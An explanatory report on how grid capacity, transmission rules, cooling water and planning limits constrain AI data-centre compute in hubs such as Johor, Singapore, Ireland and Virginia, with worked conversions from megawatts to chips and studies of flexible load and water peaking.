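# How electricity, water and local moratoria limit AI computing in data-centre hubs such as Johor, Singapore and Ireland

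## How does a supply of electricity turn into AI compute?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, though Google and Amazon also install chips of their own design. The chips' processing capacity, called *compute*, is measured in arithmetic operations per second or as an equivalent number of a familiar reference chip. Chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so a site needs power to run them and more power, and often water, to cool them. AI computing can therefore grow only where the local grid and water system have spare capacity, and some of the places that attracted data centres fastest now ration electricity, water or planning permission.

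Singapore, Ireland and the Malaysian state of Johor are data-centre hubs, regions where many large data centres share one grid and one water system. Singapore is a small city-state whose undersea cables and business customers made it Southeast Asia's main data-centre location. Its government stopped approving new sites in 2019 and has since released capacity in limited rounds. Ireland hosts the European operations of several American cloud companies, with most of their data centres around Dublin. The grid there ran short of capacity for more, and new projects now face conditions on how they connect. Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore. DayOne, an operator that builds in both places, advertises Singapore for its connectivity and Johor for its cheaper resources in *Our Markets*. Data-centre growth started later in Johor and has been much faster, and state officials screen applications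 for power and water use.

### What stands on the site, and why people measure it in megawatts

The basic unit is the server. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a common AI server of 2023 and 2024, is a 130 kg box that holds eight H100 GPUs, two ordinary processors, memory, storage, network cards and six power supplies. It draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW). Racks hold the servers, and network switches join thousands of them to work on one job. Other equipment stands outside the halls, where satellites can see it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits. According to its *Methodology*, it looks for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators (usually diesel) and an electrical substation.

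Floor area is a poor guide to a data centre's size, because a single NVIDIA rack of 2026 can draw as much power as 22 of those 2023 servers. Operators seldom publish how many chips they have, and they replace them every few years. The grid connection, cooling plant and generators remain, and their capacity in megawatts (MW) limits which chips can be installed later. Cost also rises with capacity, and Epoch AI estimates about $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking.

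A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time. One megawatt drawn for one hour is a megawatt-hour (MWh), and a million of those make a terawatt-hour (TWh). A 100 MW site running at full power all year would use 0.88 TWh. Epoch AI puts average draw at 60–80% of capacity, which would reduce that to roughly 0.5 to 0.7 TWh. The distinction between power and energy matters for policy because lines and transformers must carry the peak, in megawatts, while national electricity statistics and emissions budgets count terawatt-hours over a year. A grid can therefore have enough energy over the year but be unable to supply another 100 MW on a winter evening.

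### From the connection to the chips

The whole conversion fits in one line:

compute = (grid connection ÷ PUE) ÷ power per chip × performance per chip

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.0, all the electricity would reach the computing equipment. In practice, some runs pumps, fans and lights, and some is lost as heat in transformers. The rest is the IT load, the power available to servers and network equipment. A 100 MW connection at a PUE of 1.4 leaves an IT load of about 71 MW.

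Companies usually publish PUE as a yearly average, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. But a site's connection has to cover the hottest afternoon of the year, when cooling uses the most electricity, so dividing the connection by the average PUE overstates the site's IT capacity. Epoch AI instead uses a *peak* PUE, total power capacity over IT capacity, and assumes 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. PUE also depends on the climate and the cooling method. Evaporating water usually takes less electricity than blowing air, but it consumes water, which engineers track with a separate ratio, water usage effectiveness (WUE).

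The next step is to work out how much power each chip needs, which is more than the chip's own rating. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, but a full DGX server needs 10.2 kW for eight of them, or 1.28 kW per chip, because its processors, memory and fans also draw power. Epoch AI adds 14% for the switches and management machines between servers, which brings the figure to about 1.45 kW. At that rate, an IT load of 71 MW supports about 49,000 H100s.

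The last step is to convert the number of chips into operations per second. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but this assumes *sparsity*, a technique that skips multiplications by zero. Without it, the figure halves to 1,979 trillion, which Epoch AI uses as its unit, the H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 49,000 chips together could perform just under 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. This is a theoretical maximum, and real jobs run well below it.

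Few buyers in 2026 are filling new halls with H100s. I-Connect007, a trade outlet, reported a forecast that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation would make up over 70% of its high-end shipments in 2026 and the newer Rubin 22%. Both come in racks of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA gives 125 kW as the power normally set aside for a Blackwell rack of the GB200 type, and NVIDIA gives 227 kW for a Rubin rack at its highest power setting. Each Rubin GPU performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, by NVIDIA's specifications. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts that at about 3.5 times the GB200, which implies some 5,000 trillion for a Blackwell GPU. With the same 14% for the network, the same 100 MW connection gives:

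| | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with server and network | 1.45 kW | 1.98 kW | 3.59 kW |
| Chips on a 71 MW IT load | 49,000 | 36,000 | 20,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second, per chip | 1,979 trillion | 5,000 trillion | 17,500 trillion |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 49,000 | 91,000 | 176,000 |

So the number of chips falls by more than half while compute rises about 3.6 times. Comparing two such sites by chip count would rank them in the wrong order.

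The Blackwell column agrees with estimates for real sites. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, a profile of a large campus in Johor, estimates that the first two buildings have 50 MW of IT power and 34,000 H100-equivalents, as expected if the chips are H100s. The eight later buildings add 423 MW and about 550,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,300 per megawatt. At that rate, 71 MW would hold about 93,000. This agreement mainly checks the arithmetic, because Epoch AI infers the Johor chips from power with much the same formula.

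The Rubin column is less certain. It uses the 14% network allowance from Blackwell designs, and its figures depend on the number format. Epoch AI counts in 8-bit numbers because it believes most frontier training now uses them. In the older 16-bit format, a Rubin GPU is only about four times as fast as an H100, and the gain for the whole site falls from 3.6 times to about 1.6 times.

### What a cap in megawatts leaves open

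A hub's compute can keep growing after a government freezes its electricity supply, because compute per watt rises each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of this gain. In its dataset of some 500 systems, compute per watt at the leading sites rose by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). This measure counts 16-bit operations against the power of the whole site, including cooling. Nearly all of the gain came from newer chips, and better PUE contributed less than 5% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives roughly 40% a year for the hardware alone.

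OpenAI's fleet shows the same effect at scale. It grew roughly 9.5-fold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its compute grew about 17-fold, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Compute per watt therefore rose by about a third each year.

At growth of 1.34 times a year, a site with capped power that always held the latest chips would have 2.4 times its original compute after three years and 4.3 times after five. Real sites gain compute in jumps, when the owner refits, and refitting is expensive. At Epoch AI's rate, new servers and networking for a 71 MW IT load cost about $1.9 billion, or two thirds of the cost of building the whole site from nothing. Old halls may also not suit new racks. Fans cool the DGX H100 with room air, whereas Rubin racks need a liquid loop, and NVIDIA advises owners of existing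 sites to assess cooling, networking and space before adding more GPUs. A refit therefore adds the most compute under a power cap at sites that planned for it.

Owners can also try to run more chips on the same grid connection. Cutting PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 gives a one-time gain of 27% more IT power, and even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would give only 40% more. NVIDIA sells software that moves unused power from one rack to another. Combined with warmer cooling water and lower power settings, it is meant to let a site run many more chips. NVIDIA advertises 40,000 Rubin GPUs on 100 MW, twice the number in the table. That is a vendor's best case, which assumes a PUE of 1.1 and a site used mostly to answer users' requests, and NVIDIA was still testing Rubin when it gave the figure. If the figure holds, the original H100 site's compute would rise about sevenfold.

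Even that is a one-time gain, while the compute of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A hub with a capped power supply therefore loses share of the world's AI compute even as its own compute grows.

### Training models and serving users

The same chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips build a model by adjusting its internal numbers together over weeks or months. They exchange results constantly, so they need fast links and usually sit on one campus. Inference, or serving, runs the finished model each time someone sends it a request. Operators can spread serving over many sites and often want some of them near users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between serving and research and development in 2025, and that research and development took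 a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The amount of computing a megawatt supports depends on the mix of training and serving. Training keeps racks closer to their maximum power, so NVIDIA tells owners that a training-heavy site will fit fewer racks at first and can add more as its work shifts towards serving. Serving also depends heavily on how fast chips can read their memory, which a count of arithmetic operations does not measure. NVIDIA claims up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per megawatt for Rubin as for the GB200 on one model, while the table above shows a gain of 1.9 times. Both figures can be true, and a cap in megawatts may limit serving a good deal less than H100-equivalents suggest.

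### Five meanings of "capacity"

News reports give data-centre capacity in megawatts without saying what the figure measures. A developer first *requests* a connection, and may file for the same project in several places. The utility then *contracts* to supply a smaller amount, setting a maximum demand, which is the highest power the customer may draw. A firm connection guarantees that supply, while a flexible one obliges the customer to cut back when the grid is short. Later figures may describe capacity *under construction*, capacity *operating*, with chips installed and switched on, or the power the site *actually draws*, which can be known only from a meter. The pipeline is all capacity at the stages before operation, and the realisation rate is the share of it running by a given date.

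Contractors began clearing land for the Johor campus in June 2023. Two buildings were running with 50 MW of IT power by the end of 2024, and six were running with 240 MW by January 2026. Epoch AI now lists the site at 473 MW, which would make it the fifth-largest known AI data centre in the world by IT power. But the final increase, dated 2 October 2026, is inferred. The last four buildings looked nearly complete in April 2026, and the researchers allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity.

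Even if that timing is right, 473 MW is the load of the computers alone. With the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes by default, the grid would have to be ready to supply about 660 MW. If the campus ran at the usual 60–80% of capacity, its average draw would be about 400–530 MW.

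## Why do grids run short of room for data centres?

To supply 660 MW to one site, as the Johor campus may need, a grid company needs power stations with that much to spare even at peak demand, fuel to run them all year, lines into the district, transformers at the end of those lines, and a network that stays stable when something breaks. A shortage of any one of these can block a connection even if the others are plentiful. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a region rich in energy may still have little firm capacity at the point where a campus would connect.

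### Energy over the year and capacity at the peak

The amount of electricity a grid can generate in a year rarely stops a single project, but it can limit a whole region. BMI, a research firm, expects Johor's new data centres to need about 30 TWh a year by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). This extra demand would take up more than 90% of the growth in generation BMI expects across Peninsular Malaysia over the same period, leaving little of it for homes, factories and electric cars.

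Meeting peak demand is a separate problem. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so planners build enough power plants for the highest hour of the year, plus a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. Much of that capacity stands idle most of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study of 22 American grid areas, found that average demand was only 53% of the peak. A data centre that runs day and night uses the idle capacity for most of the year, but it also draws power in the peak hour. If the region has no surplus then, every megawatt the data centre adds to demand requires a megawatt of new capacity plus a share of the reserve.

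### Lines, and what a firm promise means

Power lines sometimes fail, so grid companies promise only what they can still deliver with one line out of service. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, because a network of N parts must keep everyone supplied with any one part missing. Suppose three 500 MW lines feed an area whose demand peaks at 800 MW. Together they can carry 1,500 MW, which leaves 700 MW free at the peak. With one line out, they can carry 1,000 MW, which leaves only 200 MW. The company can therefore promise a new customer a firm connection of 200 MW. It could offer another 500 MW on a flexible connection if the customer agrees to give that up when a line fails.

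| Lines working | Area's own demand | Free for the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 MW (peak) | 700 MW |
| 2 | 800 MW (peak) | 200 MW |
| 2 | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| 2 | 300 MW | 700 MW |

A newcomer with both connections could draw 700 MW nearly all the time, cutting back only when a line was out and the rest of the area was using more than 300 MW. But if a line failed at the peak, the newcomer would have to drop quickly from 700 MW to 200 MW, a cut of 71%. Until it did, the two remaining lines, built to carry 1,000 MW together, would be carrying 1,500 MW.

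Power divides between lines according to their electrical properties, so one line can reach its limit while its neighbour has spare capacity. Planners also have to check many hours of the year against many possible failures. In the simulations of *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026), one of the tightest hours was 8 pm on 7 November. Postponing batch jobs, which have no user waiting for them, lowered one site's draw in that hour from 3,976 to 3,193 MW, so the same lines could supply a larger data centre.

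Power lines feed substations, where transformers lower the voltage for local use. A substation can be full even when the line feeding it has spare capacity. BMI thinks substations and lines could hold back projects in Malaysia's data-centre hubs more than a lack of power stations.

### When data centres all disconnect at once

A cluster of data centres can also endanger the grid by disconnecting all at once. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the continent's grids, describes an early case in Northern Virginia. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic switches at each end tried three times to reconnect the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Protective equipment correctly cleared each fault within 66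 milliseconds, but nearby voltage still fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, and about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, dropped off the grid.

The data centres' own controls, not the utility, had moved them to batteries and backup generators. Battery systems usually return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, but many sites switch to backup after three disturbances within about a minute and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours.

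When that much demand disappears, power stations are suddenly producing too much, and frequency and voltage rise. The effect in 2024 was mild. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, told its members that a loss more than twice as large occurred in Virginia on 22 July 2026. A fault on a single line sent 2,970 MW of data centres to backup power, and the resulting jump in voltage caused more to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. Operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

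Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) why whole districts of data centres now switch to batteries during the same voltage dip. For one building, switching costs almost nothing and a crash costs a great deal, so owners choose sensitive settings. Companies then copied their designs from campus to campus.

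Whether data centres stay connected when voltage dips affects how much new load a planner can accept. Where a site's settings are in doubt, the Texas grid operator tells planners to assume that the site disconnects whenever voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and does not reconnect. If the owner documents sturdier equipment, planners use a milder assumption. On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centres. PJM does not expect the part on riding through voltage dips until 2027.

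### Building time and waiting time

Contractors at the Johor campus cleared the land and had two buildings running in about eighteen months. Major grid projects in Malaysia typically take five to ten years, according to BMI figures from October 2026, and the national utility plans to spend 43 billion ringgit on them. Waits are similar in the US, where some utilities have reported delays of up to seven to ten years for large new customers, according to Norris and colleagues. They also cite a US advisory council's finding that transformer delivery times grew from under a year in 2020 to two to five years by June 2024. A campus could finish its first building, fill it with chips and be ready to replace them before a new line arrived.

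### Why the queue is longer than the demand

A place in a ten-year queue is valuable even to a developer who may never build, so developers apply early, sometimes before they have a tenant. Applying in several places also lets them build wherever they first get a good offer. Others hope to sell a plot with a power contract attached. Even developers who intend to build request power for the whole campus at the start, because they fear none will be left when they need the second half. Norris and colleagues reported in February 2025 that requests in Ohio came to about 30 GW, against 5 GW of confirmed demand.

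If a utility believes every application, it may build lines for customers who never come and charge everyone else for them. If it believes none, the real projects wait. Utilities use three main filters:

- A deposit, which the developer loses on withdrawing, puts a price on holding a place.
- Deadlines for securing land, permits or a start on site free up capacity that nobody is using.
- A minimum payment makes the customer pay for most of the power it has reserved, whether or not it draws it. With an 80% minimum, say, a site that reserved 300 MW and drew 100 MW would pay for 240.

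In February 2026 a task force set up by the North Carolina Governor's Office recommended that the state develop special tariffs for large loads and look at reforming its connection process. Such measures are best at screening out small speculators, because a large cloud company can easily afford a deposit on a project it has not decided to build.

Forecasters count only part of the data-centre capacity that developers propose. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) gives the discount used at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies. EPRI counts all projects under construction, 75% of planned projects at an advanced stage and 10% of those at an early stage. A 10 GW pipeline with 1 GW under construction, 3 GW advanced and 6 GW early would therefore count as 3.85 GW. These percentages are assumptions about how much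 will be built, and most of the uncertainty is in the early projects.

### Ways round a full grid

*Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026) starts from the fact that with a flexible connection, the owner loses computing time, which is worth far more than the electricity it uses. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years of continuous running, that is about $0.59 for every kilowatt-hour the equipment draws. This is several times a normal industrial electricity price, so cheaper power alone would not persuade an owner to switch off, but an earlier connection might. Giving up 0.5% of a year's energy loses the equivalent of 44 hours at full power, while waiting one more year for a firm connection loses all 8,760 hours.

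FERC, the US federal energy regulator, has told six American grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large loads, including the service they offer to customers willing to cut back their power use. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June 2026 that utilities and data-centre companies were both still looking for common operating rules.

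Batteries let a data centre disconnect from the grid and keep working until the charge runs out. Supplying all of a 100 MW site's power takes 300 MWh of storage for a three-hour shortage and 800 MWh for an eight-hour one. Batteries respond within a fraction of a second, which suits a line failure, but a cold spell of several days would exhaust them.

Gas turbines or engines on the site can run for as long as they have gas. Some developers use them only until the grid connection is ready. Enchanted Rock, an American supplier, sells generators that do this and then remain as backup. Other developers plan to depend on them permanently. Ireland now requires new data centres to have generation or storage on or near the site, and BMI reports that Malaysia asks operators to show that they have their own power and water.

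On-site generation is expensive because the owner gives up the grid's shared reserve. A site that needs 100 MW from 25 MW units has to buy at least a fifth unit to cover a breakdown, and probably a sixth for maintenance. If the plant runs only as backup for a few hours a year, each kilowatt-hour is very expensive. Johnson and colleagues add that the capacity may only move from the utility's side of the meter to the customer's, and draw on the same scarce equipment. Small turbines and diesel engines also emit more carbon per kilowatt-hour than a large modern gas plant, and they release their exhaust close to neighbours.

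### How much flexible load could the American grid take?

The Duke study put a number on the case for flexible connections. Norris and colleagues took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for the 22 grid areas, which cover 95% of the country's peak load. For each area they found the highest summer and winter peaks on record and assumed that the system could serve that much again. They then added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total went over the old peak, the newcomer had to give up the excess:

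cut in an hour = existing demand + new load − record peak (or zero, if that is negative)

In an area with a record of 100 GW and 10 GW of new data centres, nothing happens while existing demand is below 90 GW. At 95 GW the newcomers cut half their draw. The researchers raised the new load until the cuts reached a set share of the newcomers' yearly energy:

| Energy given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
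|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

In 88% of those hours the newcomers kept at least half their power. The figure of roughly 100 GW has since become a slogan. In September 2026, NVIDIA, Google and Emerald AI, which sells software for flexible data centres, founded an alliance to get such sites connected faster (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). The alliance claims that flexible operation could fit about 100 GW onto the existing US grid, which would be profitable for all three founders.

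The study covers only one of the limits described above, generating capacity at the peak hour. It leaves out transmission, and Norris and colleagues warn that a flexible data centre could stay under the regional peak and still overload the lines around it. They also did not model how fast power stations can change their output. They ignored the reserve that planners keep above the record peak too, but that omission makes their totals too low rather than too high.

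In November 2026 Johnson and colleagues studied the same question with a model of 16 US regions that balances supply and demand in every hour of a year. They held power plants at 2024 levels and let the model place new load wherever it fitted best. Up to 10 GW of new load needed no cuts. At 50 GW, the cuts came to less than 0.1% of the new load's yearly energy, and at 150 GW to about 1.5%. Those shares are close to Duke's.

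One objection is that such a small percentage can include very deep cuts. With 50 GW of new load, 14 of the 16 regions had at least one hour in which the new users had to cut more than 90% of their load. Such hours averaged only two a year, but an owner has to be ready for them. Under the Duke formula, too, the 10 GW of new load must switch off completely when existing demand reaches the record of 100 GW. A contract that limits cuts to 0.25% of annual energy could mean 175 hours with one eighth less power, or a single 22-hour blackout.

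Location matters even more. Of the 49 GW that EPRI expects by 2030, developers' announcements put about 13 GW in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, while the model would have put less than 4 GW there. With the announced load and no new power plants, South Atlantic data centres would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year. Johnson and colleagues conclude that 100 GW is about twice what even their idealised cases support. They call their results upper bounds because the model ignores local lines and covers only one year's weather. However, they also assume that no region had more than its required reserve in 2024, and any region that did could take more load.

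Deep cuts in grid use are easier for a site that can run its backup generators, which most data centres already own. The owner then needs permission more than new equipment. That permission is hard to get where diesel fumes are a local issue, as in Virginia, where environmental regulators dropped a plan in 2023 to let data centres rely on their generators. A national headroom total is also of little help to a hub whose own lines are full. *Shift or curtail* (2026) criticises headroom studies in general for estimating how much flexible load fits under today's peaks but not where on the network the flexibility is needed.

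### Tests of cutting load on request

Emerald AI ran the first field test that relied on workload control alone in Phoenix in 2025, where a cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours (Coskun, 2025). The most detailed results so far come from London, where a 130 kW cluster of 96 NVIDIA GPUs ran for five days in December 2025 under instructions from EPRI and National Grid, the British network company. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo et al., 2026) reports that the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets. When given no warning, it shed about 30% of its load within 40 seconds, and in other runs it shed 40% in about a minute. It also held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. The software slowed or paused low-priority jobs, while high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed.

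Data centres can also move work to another site instead of slowing it. During a winter peak in Virginia, the same group shifted 10% of a model's live requests from a cluster there to one in Illinois. This works for serving as long as the second site has idle chips, but a training run that fills a whole campus can't be moved this way.

The London trial was small, and its conditions were favourable. The whole cluster drew less power than one NVIDIA Rubin rack can. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* notes that the operator had taken it out of production for the test, so it was serving no paying customers. Many of the people who reported the results work for Emerald AI, which supplied the software. The deepest cut, 40%, would fall well short of the 71% in the three-line example, and the owner would have to cover the rest with batteries or generators. EPRI planned a test with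 nearly 100 MW of flexible load, the Aurora project, for late 2026.

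## When does water limit a data centre?

A data centre with a grid connection still has to get rid of heat. An IT load of 100 MW produces 100 MW of heat, day and night, and the site has to move all of it outdoors. The cooling equipment and the weather determine how much water this takes, and how much extra electricity the site needs if it uses less water.

### Where the heat goes

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, follows the heat from the chip to the open air through three loops of moving fluid. The first loop passes air or liquid through the racks. In liquid cooling, pumps push treated water through metal plates fixed to the chips. The second loop collects that heat and usually takes it to a chiller, a large electric refrigerator. The third loop carries it outside, where one of two machines releases it:

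- A cooling tower sprays the warm water down through rising air. Part of the water evaporates, which cools the rest.
- A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over pipes, and no water escapes.

Many newer sites combine the two methods, running dry coolers for most of the year and wetting the incoming air on hot days.

Developers often advertise a "closed loop", but the term covers only the indoor part of the system, where water circulates through the racks without being used up. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1 GW campus under construction in Lebanon, Indiana. Its owner promises a closed loop and no water use for most of the year, but has also secured up to 30 million litres of water a day, mainly for cooling on the hottest days.

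### What a litre carries away

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat. A site that sheds all its heat this way therefore loses about 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour. Evaporation leaves the salts behind, so the operator has to drain some of the tower water and replace it. If the operator lets the salts build up to *n* times their concentration in the supply, then:

water taken in = water evaporated × n ÷ (n − 1)

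North American cooling towers typically run at an *n* of 2 to 10, according to *An Enterprise Control Methodology for the Techno-Economic Assessment* (2019). At an *n* of 4, a tower that evaporates 1.5 litres of water takes in 2 litres and drains half a litre to the sewer. At an *n* of 2, it takes in 3 litres to evaporate the same amount.

A site's *withdrawal* is the water it takes in, and its *consumption* is the part it does not return. With an *n* of 4, a site consumes 75% of what it withdraws. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), written for the Pacific Institute, a water research group, found a similar median of 74% among 36 large sites that reported both numbers. The average for American public water supplies is about 12%, because most of the water used in homes goes back down the drain.

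WUE normally counts consumption on the site. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a figure Cooley and Shimabuku give for AI data centres, the arithmetic for a 100 MW IT load is:

100,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.8 litres = 4.32 million litres a day

In May 2026 the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, published almost the same number. Its *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* puts data centres' water need at around 4.2 million litres a day per 100 MW, as much as 10,000 people use.

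Both numbers fit a site that evaporates nearly all its heat all year, including the heat its own chillers add, but few sites do this. Han and colleagues calculated WUE values from 0.06 to 1.36 for twelve large American operators in 2024. Packing the same load into fewer racks does not raise WUE, which is already measured per unit of energy, so the denser racks that Cooley and Shimabuku cite do not explain the high AI figure. Masanet shows that the choices made in past studies can change the estimated total for American data centres about 24-fold.

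Generating a data centre's electricity also uses water, but this rarely affects whether a town can supply the site, since power stations mostly draw untreated water, often far away. Cooley and Shimabuku cite studies that put the water used for electricity and for making equipment at 2.4 to 12 times what data centres consume on site. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* reports an estimate by Harvard researchers that 472 large American sites account for about 300 billion litres a year, three quarters of it for generating electricity. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher quoted in Undark (2025), doubts that water used for electricity belongs in a data centre's total, because few people count it for other industries.

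### Cooling with less water

The same 100 MW site could instead use dry coolers and add water only on hot days. Large companies that cool this way report a WUE of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.15, the site would consume an average of 360,000 litres a day, a twelfth as much as in the first example.

The cost of this design in electricity depends on the weather. A dry cooler cannot make water colder than the outside air. A tower can, because its limit is the *wet-bulb temperature*, the lowest temperature that air can reach by evaporation. The drier the air, the lower that is. If both machines fall five degrees short of their limit, a common rule of thumb for dry coolers, then typical warm afternoons look like this:

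| | Air temperature | Wet-bulb temperature | Coolest water from a tower | Coolest water from a dry cooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert (15% humidity) | 40 °C | 21 °C | 26 °C | 45 °C |
| Humid tropics (60% humidity) | 33 °C | 27 °C | 32 °C | 38 °C |
| Irish summer (70% humidity) | 18 °C | 14 °C | 19 °C | 23 °C |

On a hot afternoon, servers that need water at 30 °C can use a dry cooler or a cooling tower in Ireland, but only a tower in the desert. In the humid tropics neither is enough, and chillers have to do the rest of the cooling. If a chiller uses one unit of electricity to move four units of heat, chilling the whole 100 MW load takes 25 MW.

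Newer AI racks tolerate much warmer water, which greatly reduces the penalty for dry cooling. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled sites in 57 cities. With water entering the racks at 33 °C, cooling towers could work without chillers at least 99.5% of the time in every climate zone. Dry coolers needed 49 °C water to do the same everywhere, but 45 °C was enough on 77% of the world's land. NVIDIA's Rubin racks accept water at up to 45 °C, and afternoons in Singapore and Johor seldom pass 35 °C, so dry coolers could cool Rubin's liquid loop there.

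Some of the penalty remains. About a fifth or more of the heat in a liquid-cooled AI rack still leaves through the air, at lower temperatures, and removing 20 MW of that heat with chillers would take 5 MW of electricity under the same assumption. Fans also use more power in hot weather, and chips draw more power when their coolant is warmer. PUE doesn't count the extra chip power as overhead because it is part of the IT load. In a simulation for Tampa, Florida, *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) nevertheless found that a warm-water system with dry coolers had a higher PUE than a chilled-water system in only 9% of the year's hours, and never by more than 0.023.

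Where the penalty applies, it leaves less power for chips. Han and colleagues use a difference of 0.15 in peak PUE as their reference case. On a fixed 100 MW connection, a site with a peak PUE of 1.25 can run 80 MW of IT load, while one at 1.40 can run 71 MW, or 11% less. A hub with capped power therefore has a reason to allow evaporative cooling even if water is fairly scarce.

Dry cooling can also shift water use to power stations. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) compares dry cooling with an evaporative site whose PUE is 1.2, and finds dry cooling most attractive when the dry-cooled site's PUE is 1.5 or lower. Above that, the water used to generate the extra electricity offsets more and more of the water saved on site.

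### Why the hottest day matters more than the year

Water companies build treatment works, pumps and mains for the day of highest demand. Data centres that use water only in hot weather have low yearly totals but very high peaks. Han and colleagues compared peak-day and average use in utility accounts and planning files. The ratio between the two, called the *peaking factor*, is about 1.5 to 2.5 for most customers and typically 3 to 10 for data centres. For a Wisconsin site identified in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), Microsoft requested 2.6 million litres a day against an average of 87,000, a peaking factor of 30. Microsoft expects the site to need water for no more than 480 hours a year.

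Han and colleagues give enough detail to compare two designs for a 100 MW IT load:

| | Cooling towers all year | Dry coolers, water on hot days |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average WUE | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Average consumption per day | 2.9 million litres | 0.36 million litres |
| Peaking factor | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Peak-day consumption | 7.2 million litres | 2.3 million litres |
| Peak-day withdrawal (75% consumed) | 9.6 million litres | 3.1 million litres |

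The second design cuts yearly water use by a factor of eight but peak use by a factor of only three, and the real peak reduction may be smaller. The tower column implies that three litres evaporate per kilowatt-hour on the peak day, enough to remove twice the heat the servers produce, so its peak figure is probably a reservation with a safety margin rather than likely use. The other column agrees well with the Indiana campus, whose 30 million litres for 1 GW is equivalent to 3 million per 100 MW.

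Few towns have that much to spare. In the latest national survey by the US Environmental Protection Agency, from 2006, treatment works had an average of 2.7 million litres a day to spare at peak demand. A tank can cover a few hours, but ten days of heat at 3.1 million litres a day would take 31 million litres, about twelve Olympic swimming pools. Utilities must also reserve water they have promised to customers who have not yet built. In California, regulators can stop a utility from taking new customers once it has promised all its capacity, even if existing customers use much less.

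Han and colleagues project that American data centres will withdraw 0.6–1.1% of the public water supply in 2030 if water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level. The data centres would then need 2.6–5.5 billion litres a day of new peak capacity, compared with the roughly 3.8 billion litres New York City uses on an average day. If water use per unit of computing falls by 10% a year, the new capacity needed drops to 0.9–2.3 billion litres a day. These capacity estimates depend heavily on a single peaking factor (the ratio of peak to average use) of 4.5 for the whole industry, which Han and colleagues chose from a handful of disclosed cases.

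Lawmakers have mostly asked for annual water use. Kassir (2026), in *Transparency on the Water Demand of AI Data Centers*, found that more than half the state reporting bills introduced in early 2026 left out peak demand. Some utilities already focus on peak demand. The utility in West Des Moines, Iowa, announced in 2022 that it would consider more data centres only if they could significantly cut their peak use, and Thames Water in England has discussed restricting data centres in the hottest periods.

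### Paying for pipes, and using reclaimed water

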